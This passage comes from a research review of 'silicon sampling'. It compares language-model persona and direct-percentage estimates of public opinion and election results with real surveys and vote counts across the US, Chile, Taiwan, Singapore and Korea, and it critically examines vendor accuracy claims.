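A digital twin in the usual sense avoids the problem, since its party, ideology and vote all come from the same real person. It can still exaggerate agreement within a group, depending on how the researcher collects its answers. Suppose 65% of one group and 40% of another support a policy, and the model has learned these rates perfectly. If it returns the most likely answer for each person, estimated support will be 100% in the first group and 0% in the second. If it returns probabilities, as in THESEUS, both estimates will be correct.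 One would expect a model that gives the most likely answer too often to produce near-universal answers like those in Pew's study.

The direction of Verasight's errors changed between its first and fifth reports, as did the study design. The first report used respondents' real party and asked for the single most likely answer, and it overstated Black respondents' disapproval of Trump. The fifth used predicted party and probabilities, and its estimates for partisan groups were too moderate. The reports also used different models, so this comparison can't isolate the cause.

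Design is unlikely to fully explain the results. Ratto (2026), in *When LLMs Speak for Groups*, tested three leading models against ten surveys from the United States and Canada, using personas in every test. The models exaggerated group differences on some topics and compressed them on others, and they rarely identified the groups that differed most. They tended to erase differences in lived experience, such as access to services, which fits Verasight's poor results on health care. They were also less accurate for people with less education, lower incomes or no job, and for racial and ethnic minorities.

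Ratto found that the models' group estimates were less accurate than assigning every group the survey's average answer, which assumes that the groups don't differ.

### What the vendors' benchmarks contain

Firms that sell synthetic panels report much lower errors. According to StatSocial's *How Accurate Are AI Surveys?*, the company's digital twins have a mean absolute error of 3.3 points against published figures from Pew, Gallup and Nielsen, compared with 5 to 6 points for ordinary opt-in online panels. StatSocial attributes the lower error to building each twin from observed behaviour.

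Even if the figure is correct, it may be weak evidence of accuracy on new policies. THESEUS had an average error of 3.4 points on its five best questions and 8.0 on the other eleven. A company that happened to test it on those five could advertise it as about as accurate as StatSocial's product. Published figures also tend to be familiar ones that a model may have seen in training. Nielsen is best known for measuring what people watch and listen to, and behavioural data may predict those habits better than views on zoning.

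A buyer judging such a claim would need the list of questions, the date each result became public, the number of possible answers and the errors for separate groups. The comparison with online panels means little unless both methods used the same questions.

The consumer-goods company Colgate-Palmolive and the consultancy PyMC Labs reported that synthetic consumers reached about 90% of the reliability of human surveys. *Can AI predict what customers will buy?* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that they compared the model with 57 surveys in which 9,300 people rated their willingness to buy personal-care products. Nobody checked whether those people bought anything, and the result does not mean the method predicts purchases with 90% accuracy.

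The team that interviewed 1,000 Americans reported a relative accuracy of 85% for its twins. Relative accuracy is the share of people's answers that the twins match, divided by the share that people repeat when asked again. If people repeat 80% of their answers, a twin that matches 68% of their answers scores 85%. This adjustment is reasonable because a twin shouldn't have to predict people's answers more accurately than their own earlier answers do. But in this example, the score is 17 points higher than the share of answers the twin got right.

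Elections offer a test that neither side can choose after seeing the results. In 14 Senate races in 2026, Verasight found that synthetic estimates were less accurate than polling averages from the same day.

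## Eighteen models on policy opinions, and where their answers come from

A language model could correctly estimate public support for a policy in three ways. It could recall a poll result from its training data, which doesn't help with a policy that nobody has polled. It could apply a stereotype, such as "Republicans oppose this", which works as long as opinion follows party lines. Or it could infer what a certain kind of person thinks from what else it has learned about such people. Inference is the most likely of the three to work for a new policy with no party label, but accurate estimates of overall support on old questions don't show that a model is using it.

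Shor, Kennedy and Austin (2026), in *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?*, tried to distinguish the three explanations. The paper is an unfinished draft. The abstract gives the number of models as 18, but the tables cover about 30, and the section on the three explanations has a heading but no text. The data are extensive, though. They include 30 policy questions on abortion, the environment, guns, health care, immigration and trade, which 17,673 people had answered in the 2021 Cooperative Election Study, a large American survey. The models answered the same questions as personas based on those respondents' demographics, party and ideology.

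### Accuracy by model

These are seven of the models. The party columns give the median error across the 30 questions.

| Model | Individual answers correct | Average topline error (points) | Questions with the right side ahead | Error, Democrats (points) | Error, Republicans (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 72% | 10.2 | 83% | 12.4 | 23.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 72% | 8.2 | 83% | 11.8 | 24.8 |
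| Grok 4.1 Fast | 71% | 9.5 | 80% | 11.7 | 30.0 |
| GPT-5 mini | 71% | 14.0 | 90% | 10.9 | 19.0 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 70% | 10.2 | 80% | 10.4 | 29.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 68% | 15.4 | 77% | 11.8 | 23.9 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 65% | 24.1 | 67% | 13.8 | 28.0 |

The larger models did somewhat better, but the gaps between the well-known ones were small, and GPT-5 mini was barely more accurate than GPT-3.5, which is years older. Shor and colleagues saw too little progress over time to expect newer models to solve the problem. But most of the models they tested are small or old, and much stronger ones now exist, so their results are weak evidence about the best current models.

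To judge whether 72% is good, the team calculated the proportionate reduction in error, (E₁ − E₂) / E₁, where E₁ is the number of errors from always guessing the majority answer and E₂ is the number the model makes. Claude 3 Haiku scored 0.35, meaning it made about a third fewer errors than that guess would. That score implies that the majority guess was right about 57% of the time, which seems low for a list that includes background checks for gun buyers, a policy most Americans support. The team may have used the most common answer across all 30 questions combined, instead of the majority answer to each. If guessing the majority on each question were right 65% of the time, the best model's lead would be 7 points instead of 15.

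A model that usually identifies the leading side correctly can still misjudge the size of the majority badly. GPT-5 mini identified the leading side on 27 of the 30 questions, two more than Gemini 2.0 Flash, but its average error was much larger than Gemini's, and it missed one topline by 61 points.

Every model had a larger median error for Republicans than for Democrats, which fits Pew's finding about its digital twins. Gemini 3 Flash, one of the newest models in the test, had a median topline error of 6.7 points, but its median error was 20 points for Democrats and 33 for Republicans. The errors in different groups must have largely cancelled out in the topline.

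The models also labelled their confidence in each answer as high, medium or low. The labels were useful for some models. GPT-4.1 nano was right 70% of the time overall and 81% of the time on the 43% of answers it labelled high. But GPT-5 mini labelled 89% of its answers high and got 72% of those right, hardly better than its overall accuracy. A user would have to check each model's labels against human answers before relying on them.

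### Why party explains so much

Shor and colleagues looked for stereotypes by running the same regressions on the real and synthetic answers, as Bisbee and colleagues had done with feeling thermometers. If a model relies on party stereotypes, its synthetic answers should depend too much on party and too little on traits such as race and age.

The models relied heavily on party affiliation for every issue, and there was much less evidence that they used the other traits accurately.

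The team also used all 30 answers to place each real and synthetic respondent on a single political scale. In 26 of 27 models the synthetic parties were further apart than the real ones, and in 22 the distance was more than double. A model can exaggerate the distance between the parties while getting most individual answers right. Suppose every Democrat agrees with the party on 24 of the 30 issues, though not always the same 24. A model that always returns the party's position is right 80% of the time, but its synthetic Democrats agree with the party on everything. Claude 3 Haiku seems to have had this problem, since it was the most accurate model on individual answers but the second worst at placing people on the scale.

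These results are good evidence that the models don't accurately infer individuals' opinions, but they don't rule out that the models relied on memory. The team chose 2021 because it was the last year they could be reasonably sure all the models' training data covered, so the models may have seen published results from this survey. A model could also combine memory with stereotypes, for example by remembering that about 90% of Americans support background checks and then adding party differences around that figure. Separating the effects of memory and stereotypes would take an out-of-sample test or reworded questions like those Schröder and colleagues used.

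Supporters of silicon sampling often recommend it for studying people who are rare or hard to reach in ordinary surveys. Shor and colleagues tested this with GPT-3.5 and concluded that accuracy falls substantially for less common groups.

| Group | People surveyed | Average error (points) | Questions with the right side ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 17,673 | 10.3 | 80% |
| White Democrats | 4,652 | 16.5 | 90% |
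| Black Democrats | 1,682 | 20.8 | 90% |
| White Republicans | 4,156 | 29.0 | 83% |
| Black Republicans | 121 | 26.9 | 50% |

For Black Republicans, the model was no better than a coin toss at picking the side with more support, so a party that used its estimates to decide what they want would have been misled on half the questions. But its average error for them was slightly smaller than for white Republicans, who are not a rare group. The size of the error therefore depends more on party than on how common the group is. Black Republicans may be more evenly divided on these issues, in which case an error of the same size puts the wrong side ahead more often. The survey also included only 121 of them, which gives a margin of error of about 9 points either way, so the real majority on close questions is uncertain too.

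### The same facts in another order

Whoever writes a persona has to choose the order of the facts, but it shouldn't matter whether a person's age comes before or after their ideology. Shor and colleagues took 200 respondents and put the facts about them in 100 random orders without changing the wording. They then calculated GPT-3.5's topline for each order.

| Policy | Lowest support | Highest support |
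|---|---|---|
| Allow abortion only for rape, incest or danger to the mother's life | 21% | 41% |
| Allow abortion only to save the mother's life | 13% | 32% |
| Cut police spending | 36% | 52% |
| Join the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement | 44% | 58% |
| Increase border patrols | 32% | 38% |

The highest and lowest estimates differed by at least 10 points on 13 of the 30 policies. On police spending and the trade agreement, they put the majority on opposite sides.

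These are the extremes of 100 runs, and most runs were much closer together. The standard deviation across orders was about 2 points on the average question, so two researchers who each picked an order at random would typically get toplines 2 or 3 points apart. Some of that difference could be random, since a model can give different answers to an identical prompt, and the draft includes no comparison in which the order stayed the same. For 200 independent answers averaging 31% support, randomness alone can produce a standard deviation of at most 3.3 points. The standard deviation on the first abortion question was 4.0 points, so the order must have had some effect there. Randomness could in principle explain all of the variation on police spending and the trade agreement.

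Researchers can easily miss this kind of error because they normally use only one order, and the usual confidence interval doesn't account for the choice of order.

### Hundreds of reasonable set-ups

Besides order, researchers have to choose a model, what to include in the persona, and whether to ask the questions all at once or one at a time. Most models also have a temperature setting, which controls how random their answers are. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (Cummins, 2025) tested how much such choices matter. Analytic flexibility is the freedom to choose among many defensible ways of producing a result, and psychologists have known for years that it lets researchers find almost anything they are looking for.

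Cummins tested 252 set-ups, combining nine models at different temperatures or levels of reasoning effort with three amounts of demographic detail and three ways of presenting the questions. Each set-up simulated the same 85 people, who had completed two psychological scales, one on whether people generally get what they deserve and the other on gut feelings towards Black and white Americans. Neither scale covers policy, but a pollster would face the same choices in designing a set-up.

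Among the real people, the correlation between the two scales was 0.26. Among the simulated people, it ranged from −0.26 to 0.71, depending on the set-up. The closest estimate, 0.24, came from GPT-3.5 with a temperature of 1, detailed personas and one question at a time. Raising the temperature to 1.5 gave −0.18, and lowering it to 0.5 gave 0.00. With only 85 simulated people, chance alone would move each estimate by about 0.1. That may explain the smaller differences, but it is unlikely to explain the whole range.

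Cummins scored the set-ups on three tasks: ranking the individuals, matching the spread of answers, and estimating the correlation. Success on one task was at best weakly related to success on another, so a set-up chosen for one task can't be assumed to suit the others. Even within a task, a set-up that matched the spread of answers well on one scale was not significantly more likely to do so on the other. None of the set-ups ranked individuals well, with correlations between synthetic and real scores no higher than 0.36.

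If a researcher tries several set-ups and reports only the one that looks best, readers can't tell accuracy from luck. Cummins recommends registering the set-up in advance and publishing the results of all the reasonable alternatives. Seeing those results would also help a ministry buying a synthetic poll. If support for a policy ranges from 35% to 60% across reasonable set-ups, the ministry has learned very little about public opinion, however precise each estimate looks.

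### Asking for percentages instead of people

Asking a model directly what share of a group would choose each option, instead of having it answer as members of the group, seems to help fairly consistently. In *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses*, Gong, Sanders and Schneier (2026) compared the two methods using GPT-4o-mini, the small model that was so far off on zoning when it answered as personas. They took 84 policy questions from the 2022 Cooperative Election Study and divided its roughly 60,000 respondents into 20 groups by ideology, race and sex. For each question and group, they had the model answer 20 times as a member of the group, and also asked it directly for the group's distribution of answers.

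The direct estimate was closer to the real distribution in 77% of the 1,680 cases, and it took one request instead of 20. The persona method often returned the same answer all 20 times. On average, the persona answers had too little spread and the direct estimates had too much, but the persona method's error was about ten times as large. Personas did better in some cases where the real group was nearly unanimous, because their lack of variation was accurate there.

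Grief-Albert and colleagues had already found that assistant models do better when asked for shares. Gong and colleagues add that the direct method's errors are partly predictable. They trained a statistical model to predict the size of these errors from the group, the prompt and the subject of the question. On questions not used in training, it explained 53% of the variation in how well the estimated distributions matched the real ones. For the persona method, such predictions were worse than assuming the same error every time.

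A pollster could use the predicted error to decide where to spend money, interviewing people when it is large and skipping the interviews when it is small enough that the language model's estimate might do. This is probably the most useful positive result in this group of studies. But the statistical model explained only 27% of the variation in the error of the average answer, which matters most to someone who wants to know whether a policy is popular. It also has to learn from questions with known human answers, and a new kind of proposal may not resemble any of them.

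The direct method was still less accurate for conservatives, but about equally accurate for men and women and for white and non-white people. Part of its success may again come from memory, because the survey results came out in March 2023 and the model's training data run to October 2023. Gong and colleagues think it unlikely that the data included results for groups this specific, but they can't rule it out.

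### Checks that need no survey

All the tests so far compare a model's answers with people's answers, which don't exist for a new proposal. But some errors can be found without that comparison. Suppose a model estimates that 40% of men, 50% of women and 55% of both together support a policy. At least one of these figures must be wrong, because the combined figure has to lie between the figures for men and women.

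Neumann, De-Arteaga and Fazelpour (2026), in *Should You Use LLMs to Simulate Opinions?*, turned this idea into two tests of logical consistency. Their models rated how harmful various claims are to particular groups, on a six-point scale, as a man, as a woman and as an average person. The average should satisfy

average = q × men + (1 − q) × women,

where q is the share of men and lies between 0 and 1. The weak test requires this for most claims on a topic but lets q differ from claim to claim. The strong test requires a single value of q that fits all the claims. If the ratings of men and women are 2 and 4 on two claims, averages of 2.5 and 3.5 both pass the weak test. Together they fail the strong one, because the first implies that three quarters of the population are men and the second that one quarter are.

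The team ran the tests on all 96 combinations of six models, four divisive topics and four ways of asking for the average. Twelve combinations passed the weak test when it required consistency on 80% of claims, and two passed when it required 90%. In 19 combinations, a single mix of men and women could plausibly explain the averages. GPT-5 mini, the only reasoning model, did not do much better than the others.

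That is a poor result on a test that sounds very easy, but the test can be harsh when the groups barely differ. A model that gives ratings of 4.1 for men, 4.2 for women and 4.3 for the average person fails, although the three numbers are almost the same. Some of the newer models produced very small gaps between men and women, so some of their failures may be trivially small.

Neumann and colleagues also checked whether group differences appear where people would expect them. Men and women should give the same rating to "A circle is round" but different ratings to claims about abortion. None of the nine models tested got both right. GPT-4 and Mistral Large got the obvious facts right but showed no significant gap between men and women on abortion. One version of GPT-3.5 had women rating the abortion claims 3.4 points more harmful than men did, out of a maximum possible gap of 5.

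The team then compared the gaps with about 1,600 human ratings. The GPT-3.5 versions tended to exaggerate gender differences on less divisive topics, and the newer models tended to understate them on divisive ones. Researchers disagree about whether models exaggerate or compress group differences partly because the answer can depend on the group as well as the model. GPT-5 mini underestimated the gap between men and women on all four divisive topics, yet in the study by Shor and colleagues it nearly doubled the distance between the parties. A model that relies mainly on party could easily produce both results.

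After further training on human ratings of 40 claims, GPT-3.5 passed every check on expected differences and every comparison with human ratings. But it passed the weak consistency test less often than before, and the strong one on only a quarter of topics. A model can also pass the consistency tests without being accurate. For example, a model that estimated 40% support among men, 60% among women and 50% overall for every policy would pass both. The tests are useful for rejecting a method before anyone pays for a survey.

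### Chile, Taiwan and Singapore

Most of this evidence comes from the United States, where opinion on many issues splits along party lines and pollsters publish a huge number of results. In other countries, models may have memorized fewer poll results and may rely on cruder stereotypes.

*Emulating Public Opinion* (González-Bustamante, Verelst and Cisternas, 2025) compared answers generated by language models with a 2024 face-to-face survey of 1,482 people in Chile. It tested 128 combinations of four models, two prompts and 16 questions, and reported accuracy above 90% on questions about trust in institutions. Two consultancies funded the work.

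Only one question, trust in political parties, reached that level. GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 4 Maverick all had an accuracy of 94.0% and a precision of 88.3%. Precision here is the share of the model's answers of each kind that are correct, averaged with weights for how common each answer really is. If 94% of people give one answer and a model gives it for everybody, its accuracy is 94% and its precision is 0.94 × 0.94, or about 88%. The three models would therefore get these scores if they simply answered that every Chilean persona distrusts parties. The two best results on trust in Congress have the same pattern. A model that answered this way would get the topline nearly right but show no differences between people.

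On the state of the economy, where Chileans disagreed more, 13 models matched 44% to 55% of individual answers. Adding people's political interest and ideology to the personas helped some models and hurt others. GPT-4o-mini did slightly better for people aged 45 to 59 than for the youngest group, with no significant differences by sex or between town and country. The team did not test education or class, where Ratto found larger errors in North America.

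A Taiwanese study, *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (Ku, Liu and colleagues, 2026), set a harder task. It gave models a person's answers to 28 questions from a 2024 election survey and had them predict that person's answers to 14 others. Despite the title, all the questions came from one survey. The prompts also included the national results for those 14 questions, so the models only had to work out how individuals differ.

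| Method | Answers predicted exactly |
|---|---|
| Most common answer for everyone | 46.6% |
| Regression on demographics only | 47.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 47.6% |
| gpt-oss 120B | 51.3% |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 52.1% |
| Random forest, trained on about 960 other respondents | 58.3% |

A random forest is a standard statistical method that combines many decision trees. Ku and colleagues stress that the best language model reached about 90% of the random forest's accuracy without any training on Taiwanese respondents. But predicting the most common answer for everyone already reaches 80% of that accuracy, so the language model achieved a little under half of the random forest's improvement over this baseline. That would still be valuable where there are no earlier respondents to train on.

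The regression may help explain why purely demographic personas did so badly in the test by Bisbee and colleagues. Demographics alone predicted people's answers barely better than always guessing the most common one. The useful information was in people's other opinions, so even a very capable model could infer little from demographics.

As in the United States, the models did best on questions where party loyalty settles the answer. They averaged 67% on which party would best improve welfare, about the same as the random forest. They averaged 23% on whether Taiwan should move towards independence or unification with China, compared with 56% for the random forest. This is the central dispute in Taiwanese politics and has no close American equivalent. The question's 11-point scale also makes exact matches harder, but that was also true for the random forest. Ku and colleagues suggest that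 safety training may have made the models evasive on this subject, though their attempts to test this gave mixed results.

The Taiwanese results were better on variation, with the two best language models' predictions keeping about 85% of the real spread, compared with 72% for the random forest. Other methods also give narrow answers, because any method that predicts individuals from limited information tends towards the middle. The language models may have done well because the prompts contained so many of each person's real opinions, along with the national results.

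*The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* gave GPT-5.4 only demographic personas and tested it on 27 questions that 2,012 Singapore residents had answered in the World Values Survey. Eight were about the effects of immigration and 19 about whether various kinds of behaviour are ever justifiable. The synthetic answers had nearly no spread. For example, every synthetic respondent agreed that immigration offers people from poor countries a better life. The synthetic respondents also mostly agreed that it gives asylum to the persecuted, while real Singaporeans mostly disagreed. The researchers also measured how strongly each pair of immigration opinions goes together, and the synthetic pattern had a correlation of 0.42 at best with the real one.

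The study mainly set out to compare two ways of asking questions. The slow method sends the persona again with each question or small block of questions, while the fast one sends the whole questionnaire at once. Most researchers use the slow method, partly so that earlier answers can't influence later ones. The fast method was about as accurate on ethical questions and somewhat more accurate on immigration. It cut the running time from 335 hours to 50 and the cost from $604 to $302. Both methods erred in the same direction on 24 of the 27 questions, so the choice of method mattered much less here than the set-ups Cummins compared.

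The Singapore team prefers the fast method only for people who already accept the weaknesses both methods share. It also wants the result repeated with other models and populations before the fast method becomes standard. For Singapore, it recommends synthetic samples for suggesting hypotheses or testing survey wording, but advises against using them as evidence of what Singaporeans think.

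## The 2026 Senate elections: estimates made before the result existed

In most of the tests so far, the human answers existed before researchers asked a model to predict them, so memorization could have improved the scores. Suppose a model has memorized the exact results for 16 of a test's 20 questions and misses the other four by 10 points each. Its mean absolute error is 2 points, which would be excellent for a poll, but we should expect an error of about 10 points on a new question.

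Ordinary statistical models are easy to test on past elections because researchers can leave out later data. In *ElectIt*, Ebanks, Katz and King modeled American congressional elections using results since 1946, and they validated their model by forecasting past elections one at a time from earlier data. But nobody can remove the 2018 election from a language model trained on text about it. Researchers can use a model whose training ended before the event, as Argyle's team did with GPT-3 and the 2020 election, but the model is usually out of date by the time they publish. To test a current model, they have to record its estimates before an election and compare them with the result afterward.

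### Fourteen races

Verasight estimated the results of 14 competitive Senate elections before they took place in November 2026. It started with a population frame, a table with 21 million cells, each giving the estimated number of people with a particular combination of traits. Verasight calibrated the frame to the results of the 2024 election and to Pew's 2026 figures on how many Americans identify with each party, then drew 1,000 personas for each state. OpenAI's GPT-6-sol, a much newer model than those in most earlier tests, estimated how likely each persona was to vote for each candidate.

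Verasight froze the forecasts five weeks before the election and compared them with polling averages from the same day. The errors are in the margin between the two main candidates, so they are twice as large as the errors in each candidate's share.

| | Synthetic forecasts | Polling averages |
|---|---|---|
| Root-mean-square error (points) | 8.3 | 6.4 |
| Average error towards Republicans (points) | 5.7 | 3.8 |
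| Error left after removing that lean (points) | 6.0 | 5.1 |
| Winners called correctly | 9 of 14 | 10 of 14 |

The third row is calculated from the first two, for example √(8.3² − 5.7²) = 6.0. About two thirds of the difference in squared error between the methods comes from one method's larger Republican lean. The difference in winners is only one race, which is too small to be meaningful.

GPT-6-sol's training data could not have included the results, but it may have included early polls of the same races, and the frame already reflected how people had voted in 2024. The test therefore measures the accuracy of the whole procedure. Isolating the language model's contribution would require running an ordinary regression on the same frame and checking whether its estimates were any worse.

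The model may have leaned this way because it predicted that people would vote much as they had in 2024. Suppose Trump won a state by 55% to 45%, and 10% of his voters then switch to the Democrats. The Democrat wins by 1 point. If the model predicts that only 5% will switch, it puts the Republican ahead by 4.5 points, an error of 5.5 points.

Pollsters had a related problem. In *Total Recall Bias*, Nuttycombe and Foley found that many people who had voted for Trump no longer said so. Pollsters who weight their samples to match the 2024 result therefore give too much weight to the people who still say they voted for him, who are probably his more loyal voters. Nuttycombe and Foley estimated that this made national polls 1 or 2 points too Republican. Personas don't misreport their past votes, but a model can still assume that people who voted for Trump in 2024 are more loyal to him than they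 really are.

### Errors among the least partisan

Ballots are secret, so election results show the total vote but not how young people or independents voted. To check the estimates for such groups, Verasight had to use another survey, the CNN Voter Poll. Verasight also supplies interviews to the Voter Poll that the main American news organisations use, so this check may be less independent than one against the vote count.

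The synthetic estimates for groups had a correlation of 0.79 with the survey's figures. Most differences between groups went in the right direction, but the differences were too small. Correlation doesn't measure this error, because a model that halved every difference would still have a correlation of 1. Smith found the opposite error in Pew's digital twins, where the differences between groups were too large.

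The largest errors were for young people, independents who lean towards neither party, and people who had not voted in 2024. A persona's party and past vote are weak predictors of what these people will do, as with the independents in the GPT-3 study. They are also weak predictors of how nearly everyone will respond to a new proposal with no party label.

### The later counts

Verasight scored the forecasts against returns from November 5, when officials were still counting votes. *The End of an Era* (2026), a post on Electoral-vote.com that day, listed the Senate races in Alaska and Mississippi as undecided. Democrats later won both. Verasight does not appear to have rescored its forecasts, but its averages give a rough idea of how much the later votes could affect the scores.

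On average, the synthetic forecasts were 1.9 points more Republican than the polls. That gap doesn't depend on the result, because the same result is subtracted from both. The root-mean-square errors can change. If every final margin were 1 point better for the Democrats than the early returns, the errors would rise to about 9.0 for the synthetic forecasts and 7.0 for the polls. The two methods would tie only if every final margin were about 7 points more Republican than the early returns, which is very unlikely. The number of winners called correctly could change by one or two if Alaska and Mississippi were both among the 14 races.

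The final results also show how accurate polls were closer to the election. *Best and worst pollsters in GOP midterms bloodbath* (Stevenson, 2026), published in *Newsweek*, compared five pollsters' last surveys with the vote counts as of November 24 in six toss-up races, all of which Democrats won. The average error in the margin ranged from 2.1 points for the *New York Times* and Siena to 7.2 for Emerson. These figures aren't directly comparable with Verasight's because they cover fewer races and use the mean absolute error. Still, the best late polls were very accurate, so matching a polling average from five weeks earlier is not an especially demanding test.

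### Fourteen races, one election

The same national mood and the same mistakes about who will vote affect all 14 races, so they amount to fewer than 14 independent tests. Every miss of more than 5 points in Stevenson's comparison understated the Democrat. In Texas, James Talarico won by 12.1 points, while the final polls had him ahead by 7.1 (*New York Times* and Siena), 5.9 (AtlasIntel) and 4 (YouGov).

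If the errors in any two races have a correlation of ρ, then n races give about as much information about the average lean as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent races would. With 14 races and a hypothetical correlation of 0.5, this comes to 14 / 7.5, or fewer than two independent races.

The lean can also reverse at the next election. Morris (2026), in *Are the polls overestimating Democrats again?*, notes that polls included too many Democrats in 2020 and 2024 but overstated support for Republicans in 2022. Correcting the 2026 figures for the 2024 error would have made them worse. So although Verasight's 5.7 points are good evidence that this method was too Republican in 2026, they are a weak guide to which way it will be wrong in 2028.

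The races are more informative about whether a method can tell states apart, because an error shared by all the races does not change their order. The relevant figures are the 6.0 and 5.1 points of error left after removing the lean, and a difference of that size over 14 races could easily be chance. The study does show that a strong recent model, with good information on party and past votes, did not beat ordinary polls on the kind of question that should suit it best.

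### A simulation that leaned the other way

In *Polling Without People*, political scientists Jonaitis, Corcoran and colleagues (2026) also simulated the 2026 midterms, and their estimate was too Democratic. They based their personas on research into how people answer survey questions. Each persona had an invented biography and memories of important events, and some also had news to read. The model went through several stages before answering whether the persona would vote and for whom. They did this for one week of the campaign and used a statistical model to turn the answers into estimates for the country and for each House district.

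The simulation put the Democrats 18.7 points ahead nationally, compared with 8.7 in the polling average. Personas that used the news produced a larger Democratic lead than those without it, but this difference was quite uncertain. Jonaitis and colleagues list leftward bias among the method's remaining problems and don't claim to have shown that it is accurate.

The vote count made the simulation look more accurate than it had against the polls. With more than 115 million votes counted on November 10, Verasight reported a Democratic lead of 13.2 points. The simulation was therefore 5.5 points too Democratic, while an average of three final polling averages, at 8.8 points, was 4.4 too Republican. Before the election, the simulation had appeared to be off by about 10 points, but nearly half of that was the polls' error. This is one national figure, so it does little to show that the method is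 reliable. But the result let researchers measure how much of the gap came from polling error, which they can rarely do on policy questions.

Adding detail to personas that had only demographics moved the estimate towards the Democrats. The team calls this the correct direction, but it brought the estimate closer to the vote count only if the Democrats led by less than 7.7 points in the demographics-only estimate.

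In the same election, Verasight's personas were too Republican and these were too Democratic, by similar amounts. The two studies differ in their models, personas and races, and in October nobody could have told from either set of synthetic answers which direction its error ran.

### Favourability in 2024

Both simulations used personas, but asking directly for percentages had worked better on policy questions. In *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?*, Parikh, Cen and Podimata (2026) tested the direct method on answers that models gave almost daily during the 2024 presidential campaign. The prompt asked what percentage of voters would report a favourable opinion of each candidate in an exit poll. They compared the answers of nine model configurations with five polls by major organisations.

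All nine models overestimated how many people liked Kamala Harris. The median estimate was about 60%, 10 to 15 points above the polls, and GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo gave figures well above 80%. The older GPT-3.5 Turbo was among the least biased. For Trump, the errors were mostly between 5 and 10 points, and the estimates were too high or too low depending on the poll. Web access did not reliably help, and GPT-4o gave the same figure for Trump throughout.

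The comparison is flawed because the models were predicting the answers of people who would vote in November, while the polls were taken from July to October and three of them covered all adults. These differences could explain a few points of the error on Harris, but are unlikely to explain an estimate above 80%.

Parikh and colleagues suggest that the models did better on Trump because their training data contained a decade of coverage of him, while Harris had entered the race only recently. If so, the models had the same difficulty with Harris that they have with new policies. The team used models that are now old and asked simple questions without trying to improve the forecasts, so newer models with better prompts might do much better.

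According to Futurism, the start-up Aaru wrongly predicted that Harris would win in 2024, then maintained that its methods were still superior. One wrong prediction is weak evidence against a forecasting method, since even a good forecast can easily get a close election wrong. Ebanks and colleagues note that when a model gives a party a 10% chance, that party should win about 10% of the time, which takes many elections to check.

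A forecaster also has to disclose enough for others to judge whether a success was luck. In *Forecasting the 2026 Victoria State Election with Silicon Sampling*, Alexander has personas fill in complete preferential ballots for the Australian state's 88 seats. He mainly aims to find out which set-up choices change the forecast, and so which ones forecasters should report.

### Forecasting an event and measuring an opinion

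Elections are attractive for testing silicon sampling because they produce a vote count. Recht argues that this makes predicting them a different task from finding out what people think. A forecast predicts a quantity that does not exist yet, whereas a measurement has to be tied to something that exists now and can be quantified.

Forecasters don't need to interview voters. Many experts think that the president's approval rating, economic growth and incumbency predict elections well. If a language model predicts elections better than these indicators do, it is useful for forecasting even if none of its personas resembles a real voter. Recht suspects that pollsters, who already adjust their results with statistical models, could forecast well without their interviews. Their results would then no longer be measurements, because they wouldn't have collected any new information about what people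 think. Morris and colleagues make the same distinction when they call synthetic samples predictions of public opinion.

For scoring purposes, I think an estimate of public opinion is also a forecast of what a survey would find, and Recht himself considers language models excellent at prediction, including predicting the results of experiments. But when opinion changes for a reason the model has no information about, a survey can detect the change, while the model will usually repeat its earlier estimate.

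Election results reveal a bad forecast within weeks. Most estimates of policy opinion are never checked against a vote, and the exceptions are mainly referendums. In 2025, for example, Californians voted on Proposition 50, a measure to redraw the state's congressional districts, and Verasight (2026) contributed interviews to a survey of that year's elections. Even a referendum measures only the opinions of people who vote, on one wording and after a campaign.

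Accuracy in elections would also be a poor guide to accuracy on policies, since Verasight's earlier national method did well on voting intention but much worse on newer questions. In its Senate study, Verasight generated answers to several questions from the 2026 Cooperative Election Study before that survey's results were public. Once they are released, researchers can score the estimates knowing that the model had not seen the answers, though the comparison will be with a survey rather than a vote count.

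## Korean policy surveys and a nuclear power deliberation

Researchers can check estimates of current opinion against vote counts and ordinary polls, but they need a deliberative poll to check estimates of considered opinion. Deliberative polls are expensive, so some researchers have tried to simulate them by having language models with assigned personas debate each other.

In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in South Korea. They checked whether personas give the same answers as the public, whether personas influence one another in discussion, and whether a simulated panel's opinions change as a real panel's did. They ran the main tests on six models between August and October 2026. Their primary model was GPT-6-sol, which Verasight also used for the Senate races.

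### Eight policy questions

The study used 640 personas from a published collection of invented Korean profiles, with equal numbers for every combination of sex, age group, education and region. Each persona also had a short life story. GPT-6-sol answered eight questions as each persona, four about the environment and four about Korea's low birth rate, all from national surveys. Each question offered two positions in random order, with no neutral option.

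The estimates were off by 31 points on average and put the wrong side ahead on three of the eight questions. The public was fairly evenly divided on most of the eight, so guessing 50% every time would have been off by only 9 points on average.

One question was whether to tackle environmental problems first with tougher penalties and enforcement or with voluntary efforts. Another was whether to support housing by loosening the income limits on home loans or by reserving more new homes for newlyweds and parents.

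| | Tougher penalties: personas | Tougher penalties: public | Easier loans: personas | Easier loans: public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 43% | 54% | 98% | 53% |
| Men | 49% | 54% | 98% | 50% |
| Women | 37% | 54% | 98% | 57% |
| Under 30 | 39% | 49% | 100% | 46% |
| Oldest group | 32% | 53% | 100% | 57% |

(The oldest group is people over 59 for the first question and people in their forties for the second, because the birth-rate survey covered only ages 20 to 49.)

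The penalties question had the smallest topline error of the eight, but the personas' answers showed a 12-point gap between men and women that doesn't exist among real Koreans. The oldest personas also supported penalties less than the youngest, while among real Koreans the oldest group supports them slightly more. On housing, the same model's personas were nearly unanimous, so their answers didn't show the real 11-point gap between age groups.

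Across the eight questions, the team compared 110 pairs of groups. The personas matched the direction of the real difference in 49 pairs, reversed it in 51 and showed no difference in 10. Some of the real differences are small enough to be sampling noise, but the personas did no better on the 39 differences larger than 5 points, matching 14 and reversing 19.

The personas also varied too little within groups. In the original questionnaires, people picked their first and second choices from a longer list. On three environmental questions, two real people of the same sex, age group, education and region picked the same pair 4% to 8% of the time, compared with 46% to 47% for two personas who shared those traits.

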